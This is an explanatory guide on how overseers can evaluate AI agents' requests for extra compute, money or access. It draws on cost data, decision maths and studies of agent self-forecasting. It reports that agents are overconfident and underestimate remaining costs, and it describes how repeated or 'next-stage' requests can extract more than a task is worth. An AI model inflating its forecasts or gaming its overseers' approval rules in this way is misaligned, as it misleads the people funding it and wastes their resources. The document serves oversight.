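# How overseers should judge AI requests for more resources to finish a task

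## What is an AI asking for when it requests more resources?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools and resources. A company might use one to repair a program, search research papers or manage warehouse stock, and would normally give it a limited budget. Sometimes the budget runs out before the task is finished, and the agent may then ask for more, justifying the request by the value of the result it promises.

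The overseer is the person, organisation or system that decides whether the agent gets what it asks for. The agent makes a request when it asks for more compute (computing power), money or access than it first received. Builders, research teams and software departments also run out of money halfway and ask for more, so much of the useful evidence is about people. Agents differ mainly in speed, since one can use up its budget in an afternoon. Their overseer may also be software.

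### How a run uses up its budget

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the basic cycle in its developer documentation (*How the agent loop works*). A user writes an instruction. The model replies with text or with a call to a tool, such as a command to run or a file to open. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which replies again. Each cycle is called a turn, and the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

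In Anthropic's worked example, a user tells Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude runs the tests in its first turn and gets three failures. It reads two files in the second turn, then edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third. All three tests now pass, and Claude reports the result in a fourth turn. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the run before the edit, so the user would have paid for the diagnosis without getting a repair.

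Providers usually bill by the token, the unit of text a language model reads or writes. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). At that rate, $10,000 pays for 1.25 billion tokens of reading or 250 million of writing.

AI agents use many tokens because the software sends the whole history of the run back to the model at every turn. The user pays again each time for every file and error message so far. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real programming problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Most of the cost came from reading rather than writing, even after the discount that providers give on text the model has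 recently processed.

If each turn adds *k* tokens to the history, then *n* turns send the model *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens a turn, 50 turns come to about 2.5 million tokens and 100 turns to about 10 million, so doubling the turns roughly quadruples the total. Real bills rise less steeply because of the discount and because many agents condense their history when it grows long. Still, turns late in a run can cost more than the same number of turns near the start, and the user pays for all of them whether or not the task succeeds.

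### What happens at the limit

AI agents often run with no limit on resources. Anthropic's agent software doesn't cap turns or spending unless a developer sets a limit. Docker, whose software many developers use to package and run programs, has the same default, according to its *Budget*.

When a developer sets a cap, its effect depends on the product. Docker stops the run and shows a message naming the limit it crossed. Docker doesn't offer a prompt to continue, so someone has to edit the configuration file to raise the limit. The cap in Anthropic's *Session budgets* pauses the run and keeps the agent's history and working files, and the work resumes once someone changes or removes the cap. Both products let the step in progress finish, so a run with a cap of 50 cents might pause at 53.

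This kind of pause gives overseers a chance to consider a request for more resources, but the agent can't write one at that point because the platform stops sending the model anything once the run reaches its cap. The agent has to anticipate that its budget will fall short and make the request while it still has tokens left.

The other possibility is an automatic refill. Anthropic offers a setting called auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a threshold the customer has chosen. It is in the same list of spending controls as the monthly cap, which stops spending, and the usage alert, which reports it, but auto-reload allows spending to continue.

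*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a weekend that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent writing code with Claude. He was paying for tokens from a wallet that automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out, and he later saw on the usage dashboard that the weekend had cost $1,000. Much of Maxio's staff work under limits and have to ask for approval when they reach them, but Jenkins had no such limit. He blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes and on conversations that drifted off course.

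The sum is trivial for a firm of that size, as Jenkins said, but the wallet's $1,000 figure looked like a budget and never required anyone to make a decision. The wallet was refilled with another $1,000 before anyone had asked whether the work justified the spending. Pogorelec (2026) reported a much larger bill in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Lichtenberg repeats reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months.

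The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that nearly every service that bills by use should have a hard cap by default. A warning email is no substitute, he says, because it may arrive at midnight and the spending continues until somebody wakes up. A cap could take a business's website down, but Willison guesses, probably correctly, that most businesses would prefer the errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. A cap is less of a problem for an agent working on a task, because a paused agent can keep its work and usually has no customers waiting on it.

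The technology outlet VentureBeat surveyed 107 enterprises about whether they could stop a runaway AI agent, and Plumb (2026) reported the results in August in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*. Thirty per cent relied on the caps or throttling built into their platforms, 25% had built their own software to intercept runaway agents, and another quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models. The remaining 21% only looked at the logs afterwards and couldn't cut off spending while it happened.

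This evidence is weak because the firms described themselves, the outlet ran its own poll, and the article doesn't explain how it chose the respondents. Even with a random sample, 107 answers would leave the 21% uncertain by about eight points either way. If anything, the 21% may be too low. The four shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each firm named one main method. Some of the quarter that named sending work to a cheaper model may also have no stop, since that method lowers the cost of each step but doesn't end the run.

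### Compute, money and access

Agents ask for three different things, and an overseer who treats them all as "budget" will miss some of what a request commits.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can keep track of their own budgets, draws the most useful distinction, between internal and external budgets. An agent's internal budget covers its own computation, chiefly tokens. Its external budget covers the money, time and stock its actions commit. A coding agent uses tokens every time it reasons about a bug. An agent that buys supplies for a warehouse also uses tokens, but each order ties up money and shelf space as well.

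The internal budget is a single running total, while the external budget usually has several that interact. In the warehouse simulation that Lin and colleagues built from real company data, the agent manages stock over 24 weeks under separate limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Holding more stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but must be repaid later. An agent can be well within its dollar limit and already out of storage space, so how much more it needs has a separate answer for each limit, and extra money will not always make up for a shortage of something else.

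A request for compute is a request to enlarge the internal budget. If the overseer refuses, the only losses are the tokens already used and the value the finished work would have had. A request for money mostly concerns the external budget, where the consequences can outlast the run. For example, a server that an agent rented may keep incurring charges after the agent stops. A cap on the agent's own running costs may not cover those charges. Anthropic's session budget counts tokens, web searches and the session's running time, but it would not count a server that the agent had started on the company's account with another provider.

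Access, which fits neither budget, is permission to use a tool, read a file, or log in to a system. Requests for it come up constantly in ordinary work. In Anthropic's agent software, a developer can approve a tool in advance, block it, or require approval for each use. If a request is denied, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. None of this changes the dollar total. Anthropic handles permissions separately from spending, so a session that has paused at its cap will still accept an answer to an outstanding permission request.

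Because access has no price, it is easy to grant without much thought, and it can let an agent do damage that refusing later requests would not undo. The categories also overlap. For example, giving an agent a company credit card number also gives it money to spend.

### Four claims in one request

Suppose a company gives an agent $10,000 to speed up a data pipeline, the programs that collect the company's records and prepare them for use. The agent promises $40,000 in savings. It spends the whole budget, but the pipeline is still slow. It then asks for $4,000 more and estimates an 80% chance of finishing.

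That request sounds like one proposition, a small sum against a large one. It contains four claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. Finishing will take $4,000 more.
2. With that money, the agent has an 80% chance of finishing.
3. The finished pipeline will save $40,000.
4. The overseer has no better option than to pay.

The first is a claim about the remaining cost, which is what the company must still spend to finish. The overseer needs to know whether $4,000 covers all of it or only the next instalment, but the agent may not know. Lin and colleagues found that all five models they tested underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

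The 80% could be the chance of finishing within the $4,000 or the chance of finishing eventually if the company keeps paying, and those could be very different numbers. It also depends on what counts as finished, since an agent might well complete its changes and leave a pipeline that runs no faster.

The third claim concerns the promised value, which is what the agent says the finished result will be worth. This is a forecast of the company's future bills rather than a claim about the agent's own work, and the request may not state the period it covers. Skill at programming doesn't make an agent especially qualified to make that forecast. If the half-finished work already saves the company $15,000, then finishing it adds only $25,000, and the overseer should compare that $25,000 with the new spending.

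An agent will often leave the fourth claim unstated. The company could instead stop and keep what it has, hand the job to a cheaper model or a human engineer, start again with a different approach, or spend the $4,000 on something unrelated. The agent may know about little beyond its own task, so the overseer will usually have to compare these options. In the case of Jenkins's wallet, nobody stated or checked these claims.

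The list omits the $10,000 because it is a sunk cost, meaning money or effort already spent that no decision can recover. What the $10,000 bought can still matter, because finishing a half-built pipeline may cost less than starting a new one. But the remaining cost already reflects that saving, so the amount spent so far is not a further reason to approve the request.

Ignoring sunk costs is sound advice for any single request, but over a series of requests it can lead the overseer to approve more spending than the task is worth. Suppose the agent spends the $4,000, fails to finish, and makes the same request again, until the overseer has approved it nine times. The company has now spent $46,000 in pursuit of $40,000. Each time, the overseer weighed $4,000 against an 80% chance of $40,000, so the ninth request looked as good as the first. This pattern, in which separately approved requests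 add up to a commitment the overseer would have refused at the start, is called incremental capture.

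## When is paying for more the right choice?

An overseer should approve a request when paying has a positive expected gain and no other option has a larger one. Let *p* be the chance that the extra money finishes the task, *V* the value that finishing adds over stopping now, and *C* the remaining cost. Paying gains *pV* − *C* on average. If the only alternative is to stop and spend nothing more, the overseer should pay whenever *p* is greater than the break-even chance, *C*/*V*.

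Finishing the data pipeline would cost another $4,000 and yield $40,000, so paying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. The agent claims 80%. An overseer who thinks that estimate is five times too high should still pay, because a 16% chance of $40,000 is worth $6,400 on average, more than the $4,000 cost.

The break-even chance is low because the promised value is high. If the agent had promised $400,000, the break-even chance would be 1%, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from no chance. Almost any request passes this test if the agent promises enough value, so the overseer needs an independent reason to believe the promised value.

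A good alternative can raise the chance of success the agent needs far above 10%. Suppose a human engineer could finish the pipeline for $12,000 with a 95% chance of success. Hiring the engineer gains $38,000 − $12,000 = $26,000 on average. If the company can do only one or the other, the agent needs a chance above 75% to be the better choice. Now suppose the company can try the agent first and still hire the engineer afterwards, and the delay costs nothing. The agent's success would then raise the outcome from $26,000 to $40,000, so a 29% chance is enough to justify the $4,000.

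### What an overrun implies about the remaining cost

The $4,000 is the agent's estimate. The overseer also knows that $10,000 did not finish the job. What that implies depends on how total costs vary across similar tasks.

Suppose a task's total cost is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $20,000. If the task is still unfinished after $10,000, it will need another $5,000 on average, and if it is still unfinished after $18,000, it will need another $1,000 on average. People who say a project is nearly finished are probably assuming something like this.

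Now suppose that every further dollar has the same chance of finishing the task. Total cost then follows an exponential distribution, and the expected further cost is always the mean, *m*. If the mean is $10,000, a run that has already used $10,000 needs another $10,000 on average, and so does a run that has used $30,000.

Under a Pareto distribution, the expected further cost rises as spending grows. The distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that very expensive tasks are much more common. Among tasks that have already cost *t*, the share whose total cost exceeds some larger amount *s* is (*t*/*s*) raised to the power *a*, where *a* is the tail index and a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. If *a* is above 1, these tasks cost an average of *at*/(*a* − 1) in total, so the expected further cost is *t*/(*a* − 1). With *a* = 1.5, that is $20,000 more after $10,000 has been spent and $60,000 more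 after $30,000.

| Spent so far | Exponential, mean $10,000: expected further cost | Exponential: chance that $4,000 more finishes the task | Pareto, *a* = 1.5: expected further cost | Pareto: chance that $4,000 more finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 33% | $20,000 | 40% |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | 33% | $60,000 | 17% |

Under the Pareto distribution, a company that has spent $30,000 should refuse to fund the pipeline to completion, since that would cost $60,000 on average for a result worth $40,000. It should still approve another $4,000, because a 17% chance of finishing is above the 10% break-even. Much of the $60,000 average comes from a small number of runs that would go on to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the company can avoid paying for those only if it really would stop.

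On the same assumptions, instalments of $4,000 remain worth paying until the company has spent about $55,000, even though that is more than the finished pipeline is worth, because the earlier money is a sunk cost. The decision to continue can therefore depend heavily on the tail of the cost distribution. Overseers would need to check the cost records of past projects to see whether real tasks have tails this fat.

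### The chance of success per further dollar

The expected further cost is less useful than the chance that spending one more dollar will finish the task, given that the spending so far hasn't. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If the result is worth $40,000, the next dollar is worth spending when the chance is above one in 40,000, or about 2.5 percentage points per $1,000.

In the exponential case, each extension of the same size has the same chance of finishing the task, so if the first is worth paying for, so is every later one. This assumes that the agent can finish the task. Suppose the overseer initially sees a 20% chance that the task is beyond the agent, and otherwise expects an exponentially distributed cost with a mean of $10,000. After $10,000 without success, the chance that the task is beyond the agent has risen to 40%, and the chance that the next $4,000 finishes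 it is 20%. For the next three requests, also for $4,000 each, the chance of finishing is 16%, 13% and 10%. At the fifth request, after $26,000, it is under 8%, so the overseer should approve the first four requests and refuse the fifth.

Each failure has to lower the estimated chance of success. The agent that kept asking for $4,000 claimed an 80% chance every time. If each attempt had really had an independent 80% chance of success, eight failures in a row would happen only about once in 390,000 tries. By the ninth request, those failures were much better evidence of the agent's chances than anything in the request.

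When the chance per dollar of finishing the task only falls as spending continues, the overseer can safely consider just the next instalment, because if that one isn't worth its price, no later one will be.

An overseer who judges only the next instalment will refuse some good projects, because the chance of success can rise at a later stage. Suppose the agent needs $4,000 to build a test copy of the pipeline, which cannot finish the job by itself, and then another $4,000 for a stage that succeeds 60% of the time. Taken alone, the first request loses $4,000, but the two stages together have an expected gain of $24,000 − $8,000 = $16,000. The overseer should therefore ask for the cost of all the remaining stages. However, an agent can claim in every request that the payoff comes in the next stage, which is one way to exploit even a correct step-by-step rule.

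### Extending the run or starting again

A fresh run is often the most obvious alternative to an extension. Suppose finishing the task is worth $40,000, and the overseer gives the stuck run a 10% chance of finishing with another $4,000 and a fresh run a 30% chance at the same price. The extension gains nothing on average, because 10% of $40,000 equals its cost. The fresh run gains an average of $12,000 − $4,000 = $8,000. Even if the extension had a 25% chance, well above the 10% needed to break even, it would gain less than the fresh run.

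When runs either succeed quickly or go wrong early, a new $4,000 run can succeed even though $10,000 was not enough before. An agent that misdiagnoses the slow part of the pipeline in its first hour may spend the rest of the budget building on that mistake, and a new run might avoid it.

Some algorithms always return a correct answer but make random choices, so their running time is unpredictable. *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) shows when to stop such a run and start again. If the user knows the distribution of running times, the best policy is to use the same cutoff for every run. If not, the user can follow a fixed sequence of cutoffs (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in any convenient unit), and the expected time will exceed the best possible by no more than a logarithmic factor.

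Tim Vieira simulated restarts in *The restart acceleration trick*, a 2019 post on the blog Graduate Descent. When run times followed a fat-tailed distribution, uninterrupted runs took 7.39 units of time on average. Restarting at the best fixed cutoff reduced the average to 1.42, even with a small time penalty for each restart. The Luby sequence of cutoffs, which doesn't require knowing the distribution, reduced it to 1.59. Restarting helps here because it cuts off the few very long runs that dominate the average, so it generally doesn't help without a fat tail.

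These algorithms keep going until they succeed, while an overseer has a limited budget and may give up. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that the overseer should restart when a fresh run is more likely than the current one to finish within the remaining budget. For any fixed cutoff below the total budget, the restart policy always fails on tasks that need slightly more than the cutoff, while one long run always succeeds on them.

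Jain and Vedam also describe two tasks that look identical when a run reaches its limit, because in both cases the run has produced nothing. In the first task, every run finishes exactly one step after the limit, so the overseer should extend the run. In the second, a run either finishes on its first step or never does, so the overseer should restart it. The overseer can't tell which case applies from the run alone, and needs some outside knowledge of how such tasks usually go.

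#### How restarts have worked for coding agents

The largest test of restarts found that leaving runs alone worked better. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, including many attempts at the same tasks, and simulated a check after 20,000 tokens. If a predictor rated a run in the lower half, that run stopped and a fresh one took over with whatever remained of a 75,000-token budget. Letting every run continue solved more tasks in all four combinations of model and agent software, by about 5 to 8 percentage points. Across a wider range of budgets and thresholds, continuing did better in 216 of 224 comparisons and used fewer tokens.

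The predictors could tell easy tasks from hard ones to some extent, but when Srinivasan and colleagues gave them a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the predictors rated the successful one higher about half the time, which is no better than chance. Attempts at the same task also strongly tended to have the same outcome. A run that is going badly is therefore mostly evidence that the task is hard, and a fresh run will face the same task. An overseer who takes the 30% from the agent's general success rate has probably set it too high, because the stuck run has already shown that this task is harder than average.

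This doesn't settle what to do when an agent reaches its token limit. Almost all the runs were still going at 20,000 tokens, and many would have finished comfortably within their allowance, whereas an agent that asks for more has used its allowance up. Successful and failed runs became easier to tell apart later on.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers took 30 failed runs and launched eight new runs for each, with the budget that had remained at a chosen restart point. The new runs succeeded in 39% of cases, against an estimated 26% for continuing from that point. However, the researchers knew that the original runs had failed and picked points where their measurements favoured a restart, and an overseer has neither advantage. The result shows that good moments to restart exist, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can find them in time.

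A fresh run can reuse work from the one it replaces. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding runs that a small monitoring model predicted would fail and gave each task to a fresh run of the same model. The new run didn't have the old conversation, but it could inspect the old code changes and choose whether to apply them. This raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing after the same predictions raised it to only 66.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the code changes available without the reasoning behind them. The replacement runs had fresh budgets, so the gain required extra tokens, but the comparison between the two kinds of restart is fair.

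For the pipeline, the overseer might spend the $4,000 on a new run that can see the half-finished code. This also addresses the usual complaint that restarts waste the first $10,000.

Estimating the two chances remains the hard part, even with a good failure detector. Jain and Vedam calculate that a monitor with 90% accuracy could lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending on how often the replacement runs succeed. Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and the monitor correctly identifies 90% of those and 90% of the runs that would fail. It stops half of all runs, and a tenth of the runs it stops would have succeeded. If the replacements never succeed, the success rate falls by 5 points, and if 80% of them succeed, it rises by 35.

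Their own data suggest how much evidence the choice needs. They ran agents 194 times on 19 programming tasks. An apparent 2.29-point gain from restarting came from a single failed run, and the same policy lowered a second model's score by 42.29 points. Of the 103 comparisons they then checked with a strict statistical test, none had enough data to show which choice was better. Few overseers will have more attempts at one task than that, so the 10% and the 30% will be rough guesses, and overseers shouldn't base the decision on a small difference between them.

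### What larger budgets buy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the best data on what happens when agents get much more compute than usual. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models five times on each task under each of two conditions. The software reported whether each answer was correct in one condition and only confirmed receipt in the other. The limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, and the software summarised old material when a model's history grew too long. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. Two earlier sets of cybersecurity tests, with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens, brought the total to 12 models.

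The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the level typically used in published tests to the larger one. The last column divides that gain by the share of runs still unsolved at the usual budget, estimated from other figures in the paper. This figure is more relevant to an overseer, since only unsolved runs need an extension.

| Test | Usual budget and larger budget, in tokens | Gain, in percentage points | Share of unsolved runs that the extra budget rescued |
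|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 17% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 3% to 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | under 1% |

A fifth test, HealthBench, scores medical answers on a continuous scale. Going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

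If the break-even chance were 10%, an overseer would approve extensions for the first two kinds of task and refuse them for the others. These numbers are rough, because the mathematics test had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The gains also depend on how many tokens the AI has already used. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software tests. A coding agent that asks for more at 1 million tokens therefore has a much stronger case than one that asks at 16 million.

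AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the most direct measure of the chance of success per further dollar. On its cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, so the return on each further token roughly halves every time. The average cost of a success first falls as the budget grows, then rises because more of the extra money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. Since the return on further tokens keeps falling, an overseer can judge a request for more by looking only one step ahead.

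Individual tasks can differ from the average. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An overseer who judged such a run by finished results would have seen none at 20 million tokens and might well have stopped it.

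AISI also found that the compute an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but it still gives the overseer a quick first check. If an engineer would need a week for the pipeline and the agent got 10 million tokens, the budget was probably too small from the start, and running out is weak evidence that the agent worked badly.

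More compute helped most where the agent could tell whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Programs usually come with tests that an agent can run, but market forecasts and medical opinions don't. The scoring was also generous, since a user who receives twelve answers still has to find the correct one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on more general tasks and found that longer runs reached a plateau and that parallel attempts were of limited use because the agents often failed to pick out the right answer.

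The newest model AISI tested dates from April 2026. In most of the tests, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so current models may well make better use of an extension than these figures suggest.

### What early stopping saves and loses

In the running example, approving a request that fails costs the company $4,000. Refusing one that would have succeeded costs it $36,000, the value of the pipeline minus the price of finishing it. Only the first loss shows up on a bill, because nobody finds out what a refused run would have done, so an overseer who learns only from bills will come to refuse too often. Studies of early stopping help here because the researchers have the complete runs and can count how many would have succeeded had they not been stopped.

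*AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for agents that run on a user's own laptop. After a few steps, the supervisor estimates the agent's chance of success from signals such as the model's confidence in each token it wrote. On a set of 500 programming tasks, failed runs used about twice as much energy as successful ones, and no run succeeded after step 60, so stopping there would have lost no successes. The supervisor reduced wasted energy by 15% to 20% on coding and web research, while losing under 5% of the agent's successes.

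This trade looks worse in absolute amounts. The coding agent solved 94 tasks, so 5% is between four and five working repairs. By the paper's energy figures, the saving over all 500 tasks was less than a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents. A user with a dying battery might accept that trade, but a company would not. Pham and colleagues also found that stopping runs too readily can increase waste, because the energy spent on a run that was about to succeed then counts as wasted too.

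Wang and colleagues built a monitor that saved tokens similarly well. When they set it to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens across four models.

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did better by giving the agent a summary of a similar task it had solved before. After each code change or test, the agent rates its confidence that the repair is complete, and stops if the rating is high enough. Agents that produce several candidate repairs can also give up when the rating is very low. Costs fell by 32% on average, with a range of 19% to 55%, and no configuration's success rate fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Part of this saving comes from recognising finished work, which doesn't help when an agent is stuck and asking for money.

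Guo and colleagues also tried the method without the past examples. One agent then saved about $50 more over 500 tasks but solved 52 fewer of them. That saves about a dollar for each repair given up, and an hour of an engineer's time costs many times that.

They also compared their method with a simple extension policy. Each run got a turn limit that a quarter of earlier runs had stayed within, plus one automatic extension to the median number of turns. This cut costs by 41%, more than their own method did, but lowered the success rate by 10.7 percentage points. The drop isn't surprising, since half of the earlier runs had needed more turns than the median.

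A fixed limit can work if whoever sets it considers how many correct answers it will lose. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, studied models that reason at length before answering a question. The operator first decides what share of questions the model may get wrong because it was stopped early, when it would have answered correctly if it had finished reasoning. Dong and colleagues then test many stopping rules on questions with known answers. Among the rules that pass a statistical test for staying under that share, they keep the one that uses the fewest tokens. With the share set at 5%, a plain token limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average. A trained rule based on the model's provisional answers saved 22.7%, so most of the benefit came from setting the limit carefully.

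An overseer could set an agent's budget in the same way, by letting a sample of runs continue well past the proposed limit and counting how many succeed after it. That costs money, but it is the only way to find out how many successes the limit would prevent. The estimate also goes out of date when the work changes. When Dong and colleagues tuned a rule on one set of questions and applied it to another, it lost more than the permitted 5% in 18 of 44 cases. Retuning it on the new questions brought the loss back under 5% every time.

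## Can AI agents predict their own costs and success?

In the request for $4,000, the agent forecasts its own remaining cost and its chance of finishing. In most tests that compared such forecasts with actual results, agents spent more than they had predicted and succeeded less often. Both errors make a request look better than it is.

### Predicting the cost before starting

Bai and colleagues also asked their eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on the same 500 software repairs, from a set called SWE-bench Verified. Before each repair, the agent could explore the code and run the existing tests, but it had to return an estimate instead of a fix. Each model made three predictions per problem.

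The best correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in token use between problems. All eight models tended to underestimate, especially for the tokens that agents read, which make up most of the bill. Estimates for these stayed low even when the actual totals ran into the millions.

The instructions included a worked example of an estimate. When Bai and colleagues removed it for two models, the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21 and the underestimates grew. The correlation for an agent that estimates without an example may therefore be much lower than 0.39. Estimating can also use a lot of tokens. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair, although GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

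No agent could predict its costs exactly, because the same model spends different amounts on different runs of the same problem. The largest gap between runs on one problem was 30-fold, but on average the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the cheapest run costs $1,000 and the most expensive $2,000, an estimate of $1,400 is off by at most 40%. So on a typical problem, this random variation leaves room for much better estimates than the agents gave.

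Bai and colleagues also ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off or fell. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. An overseer can look for this pattern in the log of a run that has exhausted its budget. The case for more money is weaker if the agent keeps returning to the same few files than if it is still reaching new parts of the problem.

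Human judgements of difficulty did not predict cost much better. Nearly 7% of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. AISI found a clearer link between human time and compute across a much wider range of tasks, but an overseer can't use it to tell whether the pipeline needs $4,000 or $8,000.

### Estimating what is still needed

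An agent that asks for an extension has already done part of the work, so it should know more than one that hasn't started. Lin and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs:

1. The agent works on a task without a budget limit, while software records every turn, its cost and the final outcome.
2. The researchers show the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, with a summary of what the run has used so far.
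3. The model gives a range for what it still needs to finish within a stated budget, or answers that finishing is impossible.
4. The researchers repeat the question at later turns and compare each answer with what actually happened.

If a run used 30,000 tokens in total and had used 10,000 by turn five, a correct range at turn five would include the remaining 20,000. Asking for estimates about a recorded run keeps the tokens used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

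Lin and colleagues tested five models in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several searches, software repairs, and the warehouse simulation. Every model tended to underestimate the remaining cost in all four settings. On software repairs, the models' ranges included the true figure between 6.5% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. The best result in any setting was 50%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse simulation. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating.

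The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. With the pipeline's original $10,000 budget, a warning would typically have come after about $8,000 had been spent.

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs used and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

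These totals combine very different results. The largest savings, 42% to 91%, came from the warehouse, where the researchers had set half the targets and budgets so that the run would miss them. The warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. On software repairs, the policy saved 7% to 51% and raised no false alarms at any point the researchers sampled. On the search questions, it saved almost nothing for four of the five models because most runs ended before a warning could help. The software figures are the most relevant to the pipeline, but they come from only 64 runs per model.

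All five models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand, so they might do better with more time to think. Barkan and colleagues' results, below, give some reason to doubt that this would help much.

### Predicting success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine work contracts. Each contract was a small programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could decline it for free. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success and could see the results of its earlier contracts.

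Every model was overconfident and, despite the failures it had seen, still put its average chance of success above 50% at the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer. Its profits rose because it took fewer risks, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing.

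The models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success, the expected gain from a contract is 60 cents, so accepting is the right choice. But if the true chance is 50%, the expected gain is zero. An agent can therefore make a logical case for more money from a probability that is far too high, and an overseer who checks only the reasoning in the request would miss the error.

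In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and, after every tool call, estimate their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected predictions to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering predicted no better than the others.

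The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Their estimates were therefore most useful early in the run, when their confidence differed most between the two groups. By the time an agent runs out of budget and asks for more, its confidence may also have risen on the tasks it will fail. Most of the OpenAI models instead became modestly better at telling the two groups apart as the run went on.

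Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success at several points. In one version, the researchers told this copy to look for bugs in the finished repair before estimating. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before the run | A quarter of the way through | Three-quarters of the way through | After the run | After looking for bugs |
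|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

In the headline result, Gemini's predicted success rate was 77%, but its actual rate was 22%. Its forecast before the run was even further off, at 99%. An estimate that is almost always close to 100% can't help an overseer choose between tasks.

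Confidence fell during these runs, whereas it rose for the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to check an unfinished run for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work. The drop in confidence was not much use as a warning of failure, because it was similar in successful and failed runs. For Claude it was slightly larger in the successful ones, so an overseer who stopped runs when Claude's confidence fell might have stopped the wrong ones.

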